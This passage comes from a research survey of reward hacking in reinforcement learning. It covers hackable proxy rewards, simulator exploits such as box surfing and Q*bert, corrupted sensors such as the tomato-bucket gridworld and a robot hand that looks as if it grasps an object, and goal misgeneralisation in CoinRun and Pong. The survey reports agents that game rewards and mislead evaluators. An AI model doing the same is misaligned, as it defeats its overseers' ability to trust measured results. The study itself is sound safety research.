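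One group of agents got a bonus for every step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, and lost nothing for stepping away. Such an agent can collect a total bonus of up to about 2.0 by shuttling between two neighbouring squares. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and almost all of their final test episodes contained loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then used the same distances in the potential-based form, and 17 of 20 agents learned at least something.

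The straight-line potential still gave no clear advantage over having no bonus. On the lava map, agents trained with it ended with an average success rate of 61 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for agents without a bonus, but the runs varied too much to establish a difference. With a potential that followed the shortest open path, the average was 93 per cent, probably because that potential directed agents to the gap.

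The straight-line potential also led agents into the lava more often. During the first 500,000 steps, 53.3 per cent of episodes ended there, compared with 22.5 per cent without a bonus. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the theorem requires it to be 0 wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether an episode ends in the lava or at the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has just started training has not yet learned that.

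Even the shortest-path potential sometimes hurt learning. On the wall map, with a narrower field of view, three of the ten agents that used it got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten agents without a bonus learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, but it failed. The experiments used only two tiny maps and one learning algorithm, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. Still, the results show that bonuses with the same best policy can affect training very differently.

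### When a proxy is hackable

Shaping theory starts from a reward that the designer trusts. Often the designer has only a proxy and would like to know whether it is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question precise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

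$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is *hackable* if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and true rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which the owner values at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner.

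Treating all the rooms alike can also be safe or unsafe, depending on their true values. If those values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 for each room never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. A designer can safely leave out details only if together they matter less than any single detail that remains.

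Even the proxy that ignores the kitchen is safe only because the robot must make a definite choice of which rooms to clean. If the robot could act at random, a higher proxy score could go with a worse result for the owner. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans each room with a probability of 0.4 (1 versus an average of 0.8), but it is worth less to the owner (1 versus an average of 1.2).

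Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Each reward can score mixtures of the best and worst policies from 0 to 1. The attic robot scores one half on the proxy and one third on the owner's reward, so any mixture that scores between those values ranks below the robot on the proxy but above it on the owner's reward. Two rewards can avoid such reversals over all random policies only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant, which leaves the agent nothing to learn.

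Almost any useful proxy will fail that standard, including many that would do no harm in practice, because the definition covers every conceivable pair of policies and ignores the size of the loss. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative. They also show that, if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, there are always some unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

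In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) aimed to define reward hacking in a way that matches how people actually use the term. Their definition starts with a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy.

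The required correlation rules out an agent that maximises the exact opposite of the true reward. Such an agent would do terribly, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy. The boat race probably fits the definition if human players are the base policy. People who get further round the course presumably hit more targets, though nobody seems to have measured the correlation, and the agent raced worse than they did. The definition's weakness is that whether an agent counts as hacking depends on the base policy. If that policy is poor enough, an agent can do slightly better than it, ignore most of what the designer wants, and still not count as hacking.

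### What happens when the agent gets stronger

Krakovna and colleagues argued that a weak algorithm may stay closer to the designer's intention because it never finds the loophole. Pan and colleagues tested this idea in four environments: road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and trained agents on them, using neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They then scored the agents on the reward they had chosen as the true one.

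In one traffic task, the agent controls one car, which has to join a motorway from a slip road. The intended goal is a short average journey time, but the agent is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down and greatly outnumbered the stopped car. It also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived.

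For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of these five, it fell suddenly as the agents' behaviour changed at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Testing only the smaller agents would have given little warning of the fall.

For the other four rewards, larger networks did not cause this harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and picked up more points at checkpoints. A flaw in the reward matters only if the proxy and the true reward diverge as agents play better, which did not happen here.

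Pan and colleagues also made agents stronger in other ways, with broadly similar results:

- When they trained an agent for longer on a Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.
- When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward dropped.
- When they gave the epidemic agent more test results, its true reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy.

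Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward may not reveal that the proxy is flawed. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the correlation was positive even for agents that had exploited the flaw. Their detectors, which compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, were also unreliable. Each scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

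These results support Krakovna and colleagues' argument, but five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often stronger agents do harm, because the researchers designed flawed rewards on purpose. Some of the verdicts also depend on what they chose as the true reward. In the diabetes task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, at \$0.32 a unit, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles in the same simulator, making health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin.

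Laidlaw and colleagues found reward hacking in all three of the simulators that they took over from this study. They did not set out to compare weaker and stronger agents. They wanted to know how far an agent can safely depart from its base policy, and they proved a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

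Both gains are relative to the base policy, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The correlation between the rewards is $r$, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how it spreads its time over situations and actions. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward has improved by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

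This suggests subtracting a penalty for $\chi^2$ from the proxy reward during training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher (less negative) numbers are better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
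| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three simulators, and in two of them the agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, the agent barely improved on the base policy. The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because they are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who has only a proxy could not choose the strength that way.

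A more common penalty is based on how much the agent's choice of action in each situation differs from the base policy's. In the diabetes simulator, an agent with this penalty did no better than the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but over time it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

### Rewards that differ from the aim on purpose

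It would be natural to conclude that a designer who can measure the true aim should always use it as the reward. Singh and colleagues, the group behind the playroom agent, showed in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (2010) that this can be wrong when the agent has limited time to learn. They separate the reward $r$ that the agent learns from and the *fitness* $F$ by which someone else judges its whole lifetime $h$. The *optimal reward* is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

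$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

The average covers the environments the agent might face. The designer can always choose fitness itself as the reward, so the optimal reward never does worse than fitness. Whether it does better depends on the agent and the environment.

Their test used a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. In one condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000, so it could not receive a reward for eating during the first half of its life.

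Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 environments. The best one gave a high reward for having just eaten, as one would expect, but it also gave a hungry agent a higher reward for a half-open box than for a closed one. The agent therefore practised opening boxes before there was any food in them, and when food appeared it had already learned where to go and what to do. It achieved higher fitness than any agent whose reward depended only on eating. The best reward also outperformed the eating-only rewards when food was available from the beginning.

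A reward for opening boxes helps because the agent has limited time to learn. Its learning algorithm would eventually converge on the best policy for any reward, so with unlimited time it would need this one less. The shaping rewards for the Lego task helped for a similar reason.

The method doesn't help a designer who has only a proxy, because the search needs an exact measure of fitness to compare candidate reward functions. It can also go wrong if the extra reward is too large. With some of the reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time than with the best one, but did not take the time to eat.

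## Flaws in simulators and sensors

A reward that expresses the designer's aim well can still lead to unwanted behaviour. The agent earns the reward in a simulator that only approximates the world, and a sensor or a person judges what the agent has done. Either the simulator or the judgement can be wrong in ways the designer never considered.

### Bugs and shortcuts in the simulator

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid and moves on to the next round after completing the current one. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it. At each stage, their program makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters, and has every copy play the game. The next network is a weighted average of the best 50.

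One of the resulting networks completed the first round and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game didn't advance to the second round, but the platforms started to blink and the score rose to almost a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who had used the score to measure how well a network plays, write that they do not know why this happened. An evolution strategy can find such a bug without anyone understanding it. If the noise happens to make one copy trigger the bug, that copy ranks first and the average moves towards it.

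The network could not trigger the bug reliably. It played 30 test games from slightly different starting conditions and scored low in 22 of them, so few of its games scored near its average of about 263,000 points. The other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, so neither seems to have learned to use the bug.

Another network found a loop in Q*bert that didn't depend on a bug. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could do the same again. The boat in the lagoon also earned points for something it could repeat.

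Some flaws are simplifications that programmers make on purpose. Lehman and colleagues describe swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a simulator. The simulator calculated movement with Euler's method, which advances in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for typical movements, but errors built up when a creature moved fast. Some creatures evolved to exploit these errors by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

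A weight bouncing on a spring shows why speed matters. Without friction, a real weight keeps the same energy forever. Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

$$1 + \omega^2 h^2,$$

where $h$ is the length of the time step and $\omega$ measures how fast the weight oscillates. Suppose $h$ is a hundredth of a second. If $\omega$ is 1, which means one bounce in about six seconds, the weight gains 1 per cent of its energy each second, and nobody would notice. If $\omega$ is 20, or about three bounces a second, its energy grows fiftyfold each second. (Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, so these figures only illustrate the effect.)

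Longer time steps also increase the error. To save computing time, another simulator in the collection estimated how large a time step it could use for each creature's movements. Creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells, for which the simulator used a large time step. Its programmers had treated the time step as a technical setting, but a creature could change it by changing its body.

Reinforcement learning agents also exploit simplified physics. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps they could move or lock in place. At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team earned anything for handling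 objects.

In a hide-and-seek game, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes after about 25 million episodes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and by about 110 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected development to stop once the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

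This "box surfing" works because the movement action applies a force to the agent whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent grips the box beneath it, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate can't drag it by pulling at its sides, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as their hands pull. In the simulator, the movement force has no such opposing force. The designers seem to have assumed that an agent would move itself only while standing on the floor. Surfing let the seekers see into shelters they could not otherwise enter, which earned them points. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

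A bug reported in 2018 in OpenAI Gym, a collection of training environments, involved a simulated robot arm that was supposed to move a block on a table. The arm could move the table instead. The designers presumably assumed that the table would stay in place.

### Fireballs that never form

Programmers wrote the simulators above by hand. A neural network can also learn to imitate a game from recordings, and an agent can then train inside the imitation. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) did this with a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The agent's score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100.

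Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the numbers for the next picture and whether the agent would die. Together the two networks could simulate the game. They then used an evolutionary method to find a small controller that survived as long as possible in the simulation.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. No movement has this effect in the actual game. The simulation was reliable only in situations like those in the recordings, and the controller could reach others. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the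 game engine's memory.

To fix this, they made the imitation less predictable. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. The table shows the average survival time, in steps, of agents trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | In the imitation | In the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
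| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived almost to the time limit in the imitation, but in the actual game it did slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210 steps. The imitated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had no reason to exploit flaws in the imitation or learn to dodge. At 1.15, the imitation was more random, and a trick that suppressed fireballs once would probably fail the next time, so agents had to learn to dodge. At still higher temperatures, the imitation became so hard that they learned less.

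The score in the imitation doesn't help in choosing the temperature, because it is highest at the setting where the agent does worst in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best of the five settings only because they could also test the agent in the actual game. Someone who builds an imitation because the real task is too slow or dangerous to practise may not be able to run that test.

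### Does a patch end the problem?

The simulated walker slid along the ground by hooking its legs together. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. An abstraction here is a simplified description of a task, which leaves out whatever the designer thinks doesn't matter. The same mistake can occur without a simulator. For example, the designer of a system for directing road traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

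Fixing one simulator bug may often leave others for the agent to find. The hide-and-seek project is a good test of this because its designers repaired the simulator and kept training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts from machine learning, reports that the play area originally had no boundary. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away from the seekers forever, holding the wall behind them as a shield. The designers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going too far outside it. This ended the running, but the hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the boundary wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

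The same collection describes two exploits in a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, where each unit in an army has its own agent. Agents rewarded for damaging the enemy let certain enemies regrow their shields and then damaged them again. In other experiments, the units ran outside the area in which the agents controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in program took over and fought the battles. The rewards kept rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they watched the games. They then changed how the boundary worked to prevent the exploit.

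Dharna and colleagues describe the second exploit as emerging after the first had been fixed. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, places the second exploit in "the first experiments", which had no reward for damage. The two exploits may well have arisen independently. If so, they show that one environment can have several flaws, but not that fixing one exploit led to another. The hide-and-seek history is better evidence of fixes leading to new exploits.

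Patches sometimes work. Baker and colleagues doubt that hide-and-seek agents would go beyond the six stages of strategy they observed unless someone extended the environment. A small simulator has a limited number of bugs worth exploiting, and patient programmers might remove them all. As with the catalogues, though, we can't use stories about repairs to estimate how often one patch is enough.

The best support for Krakovna and colleagues comes from an experiment with no simulator to patch. Dharna and colleagues recount how, in 2002, Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to configure a physical circuit. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady electrical rhythm, and left out the capacitors that such circuits normally use for timing. One circuit scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate steadily. It had become a radio receiver, with its printed tracks acting as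 an aerial that picked up signals from nearby computers. Those signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that the experimenters measured. The equipment worked properly, but the experimenters had not thought of the computers in the room as part of the circuit's environment.

In hindsight, almost any unexpected solution can be called a failure of abstraction, so the phrase doesn't help a designer predict which assumption an agent will break. It fits the radio and box surfing cases well but adds little to the Q*bert case, where the game seems to contain a programming error. In practice, it is useful as advice to keep watching what agents do after a repair.

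### When the measurement is wrong

A sensor can also mislead even when the simulated world behaves as the designer expects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated garden built to study this. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent steps onto a square that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, although none has changed.

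Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted the plants that were really watered. They trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each. Both reached high rewards but did badly on the hidden score, because they learned to stand in the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. An agent in the bucket gets the maximum reward while the plants gradually dry out. Of the plants that were wet when it stepped in, about 22 per cent are still wet after 50 steps ($0.97^{50}$) and about 5 per cent after 100.

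The researchers put the bucket there deliberately, so the result says nothing about how often agents come across such an opportunity. They also trained each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs before averaging, so we can't conclude that every run ended in the bucket. What the experiment does establish is that ordinary learning algorithms have nothing that would stop them from using it. (Researchers have since tried gridworlds like this one on language models, which a later section discusses.)

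It is hard to say what the agent should have done with the information it had. Leike and colleagues ask how it could know that the square only changes what it sees. The square might instead have turned on a sprinkler that waters the whole garden, in which case standing there would have been an excellent solution.

A person who judges an agent from a video also relies on a sensor, the camera. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The program learned its reward from a person who repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. But the person saw the scene from only one angle, and a flat picture doesn't show how far away things are. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it was holding the object but wasn't touching it.

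Hovering in the right place was much easier for this agent than grasping, and the human evaluator rewarded both because they looked alike. This is a simpler description than that of Krakovna and colleagues, who say the agent learned to "fool" the evaluator. The researchers who trained the agent solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

An agent may also avoid a flaw in the measurement because it has learned to do the task properly. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned from videos of people playing Minecraft and then trained further with rewards for making certain items. The reward program checked whether an item appeared in the agent's inventory. An agent could make an item appear there without crafting it by closing a menu at the right moment. The item was useless but still earned the reward. An agent that had learned from a wide range of videos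 came to rely on this trick and never made a wooden pickaxe. Another, trained beforehand only on the opening minutes of human games, did not use the trick. The researchers suspect that it was already better at basic crafting, so it could use real tools to reach more valuable items, which earned more in the long run than the trick did.

### Why more readings don't help

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe such cases in general terms in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They distinguish the *true reward*, which reflects what the designer wants, from the *observed reward*, which reaches the agent through a channel that may be faulty. The agent has to come close to maximising the true reward even though its data may be corrupt. They point out that this is harder than coping with ordinary noise because the errors in the observed reward may not cancel out on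 average.

In an invented example with ten tomato plants, seven are wet on average if the agent tends them, but only one is if it stays in the bucket.

| What the agent does | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tends the plants | 7 | 7 on average, with a random error of about 2 |
| Stays in the bucket | 1 | 10 every time |

Random errors cause little trouble. The average of $n$ independent readings has a typical error of $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 after 100 readings and 0.02 after 10,000. The bucket's reading is too high by 9, and averaging 10,000 such readings doesn't reduce that error. More data therefore makes the agent more certain that the bucket is worth 3 points more than tending the plants, when it is worth 6 points less.

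An agent that tried to work out the truth would do no better with these data. Suppose it starts by giving a probability of 1 per cent to the idea that the square controls a sprinkler and 99 per cent to the idea that it only hides dry plants. Both ideas predict a reading of 10 every time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a sprinkler after $n$ readings is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1^n}{0.01 \times 1^n + 0.99 \times 1^n} = 0.01.$$

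The readings don't help the agent tell the two cases apart, because they would be the same in both. The hovering hand is a similar problem. With more clips from the same angle, the evaluator would only have approved hovering more often, whereas depth cues added information that the picture had lacked.

Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn about the reward in one situation while it is in another. Leike and colleagues explain that this lets the agent compare several sources, so it can detect and discard corrupted observations. In the garden, three fixed cameras might show that only one plant is wet while the agent stands in the bucket. With a single camera, the agent could detect that one of the two readings was wrong, but not which one. Everitt and colleagues also compared several existing ways of learning what people value. Based on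 how the feedback reaches the agent, they judged the safest to be learning from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees the reward only some of the time.

They also studied a method that needs no extra source. Instead of choosing the option with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random from all those that seem good enough. Suppose 20 places in the garden have an observed reward of at least 7. Eighteen are really worth 7, and the other two are buckets that show 10 and are worth 1. An agent that maximises the observed reward goes to a bucket and gets 1. An agent that picks at random gets an average of

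$$0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 1 = 6.4.$$

This works only if corruption is rare. If 15 of the 20 places were buckets, the average would fall to 2.5. The agent also gives up some reward whenever the highest reading is genuine.

### The robot that shuts its eyes

The best-known example of a corrupted sensor is a thought experiment. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes instead of cleaning. In another version, it turns off the lights. Nobody seems to have reported a trained robot that does either.

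Whether the robot benefits from shutting its eyes depends on the reward. Suppose it loses 1 point per step for each mess it can see, there are four messes, and each takes five steps to clean up. If it cleans them one after another, it loses $20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50$ points. If it shuts its eyes at the start and keeps them shut, it loses nothing. If it instead earns a point for every mess it picks up, shutting its eyes gains it nothing and would probably make it clean worse. But it could then earn more by dropping the dirt and picking it up again, like the boat returning to the same targets.

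The two versions also call for different safeguards. A second camera on the ceiling would reveal the mess if the robot merely closed its eyes. It would be useless in a dark room, where one action has blinded both cameras. Comparing several sources helps only if the agent can't corrupt them all in the same way. (The agent in the playroom also turned off a light, but that did not corrupt its reward.)

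Apart from the tomato garden, the nearest case involving a trained agent comes from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game. In a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues, retold by Dharna and colleagues, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent was credited with success in an unprecedented 40 per cent of games, but the researchers found that it stayed on the first level, where it hunted for and ate a creature called a yellow mold. This made its character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen took on a new, random appearance at each step. Often, a monster beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward program, which checked only appearances, counted the task as complete.

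The hallucination was part of an ordinary game, whereas the bucket had been added to tempt an agent. Agents trained on the same task with earlier algorithms had not found the trick. The researchers think their agent found it because it explored better, helped by an additional reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress.

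## When the reward is right and the cue is wrong

An agent can learn the wrong cue even when the reward measures exactly what the designer wants and every sensor works. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must dodge monsters and other obstacles. It earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the default version, the coin is always at the right end of the level.

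In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since agents received it for touching the coin wherever it was.

### Why the return cannot settle it

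In the training levels, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads right both take the agent to the same place. If they choose the same action in every situation during training, they earn the same reward at every step, so the return doesn't favour either one. Osei's cleaning robot had the same ambiguity because its dirt never moved.

Now suppose that the coin lies somewhere else in a share $p$ of the levels, and that an agent heading right touches such a coin by accident with probability $q$. If both policies always survive, the one that heads for the coin averages 10 points per level, and the other averages less by

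$$10\,p\,(1-q).$$

When $p$ is 0, the difference is 0. When the coin moves in 2 per cent of the levels, ignoring it lowers the average score by at most 0.2 points per level, or by 0.1 if the agent hits half of the moved coins by accident. A small difference in skill can offset a loss of this size. An agent that seeks the coin but dies in 5 per cent of levels averages 9.5 points, about the same as one that never hits a moved coin but dies in only 3 per cent of levels.

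Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they consider training that stops within some small distance of the best average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of levels in which the two goals require different behaviour is no larger than that distance, training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level. For example, if the coin is moved in 2 per cent of levels, an agent within 2 per cent of the maximum score may still be ignoring it. They prove only that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely.

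The CoinRun failure is a case of goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carry over to the new levels, but its behaviour there serves a different goal from the one the reward describes. The term comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. The agent doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. The definition also requires that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, so an agent that just gets stuck or acts at random there has a capability failure instead.

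Langosco and colleagues tried to measure this distinction by comparing how probable a path would be if something were heading for a goal with how probable it would be if something were following fixed local rules. They tested the method on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that they were goal-directed. For paths that were random except where they met a memorised route, it gave 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the games the researchers judged the agents' goals by watching the agents' behaviour.

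### Coins, cheese and keys

The coin had some effect on the CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level in training missed it less often than this. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they touched it mostly by accident. The results differ slightly, but in both experiments the coin had little influence on where the agent went.

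Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin had a random position. Randomising just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. With so few levels randomised, an agent that ignores the coin loses little reward on average. But 2 per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and in each of them the agent could earn up to 10 points more by going to the coin. It loses nothing by doing so in the other levels, so even a weak push towards the coin may add up over a long training run.

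Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level was enough for their agents to collect it anywhere in the level.

A position cue was harder to remove in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the maze's upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within regions of different sizes around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed the cheese. A cue can therefore persist in training even when a better one is available.

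In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position was no help. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually followed colour rather than shape, going to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

This is a mistake only if the designer wanted a line, since the training reward fits "go to the yellow thing" equally well. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a case study of this experiment, obtained the same result in simplified five-by-five mazes without dead ends. It also reports that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching an object is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the useful measurement is which object the agent reaches.

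In the keys-and-chests game, an agent walks through a maze and picks up keys, each of which opens one chest, and it earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

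This agent kept collecting keys after they no longer reliably led to chests. It had never earned reward for keys, and it did not mistake them for chests. But during training, picking up a key had almost always led to a chest, so it was a sign that reward was coming.

### Steering by the opponent's paddle

The coincidence in CoinRun was easy to spot once someone thought of moving the coin. Pong, one of the simplest and most widely used Atari games, has a similar coincidence, but researchers had trained agents on it for years before anyone described it. The agent moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to hit a ball past an opponent controlled by the game. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the agent's final score difference is between −21 and 21.

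Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the height of the ball with a small delay. They had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6 per cent, and two measures that compare only the order of the heights gave 99.5 and 96.4 per cent. An agent can therefore put its paddle in nearly the right place by copying the height of the opponent's.

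They found this because they had built agents whose decisions a person can read. A program lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and passes these to a decision tree that chooses the action. In the tree for Pong, a decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed largely to ignore the ball.

The scores did not reveal this. The readable agents averaged 17.2 points, and ordinary neural-network agents that learned from the screen image averaged 16.4. A human player scored 14.6 and random play −20.7. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent could no longer catch the ball, although it was still on the screen, and their scores fell to the level of random play.

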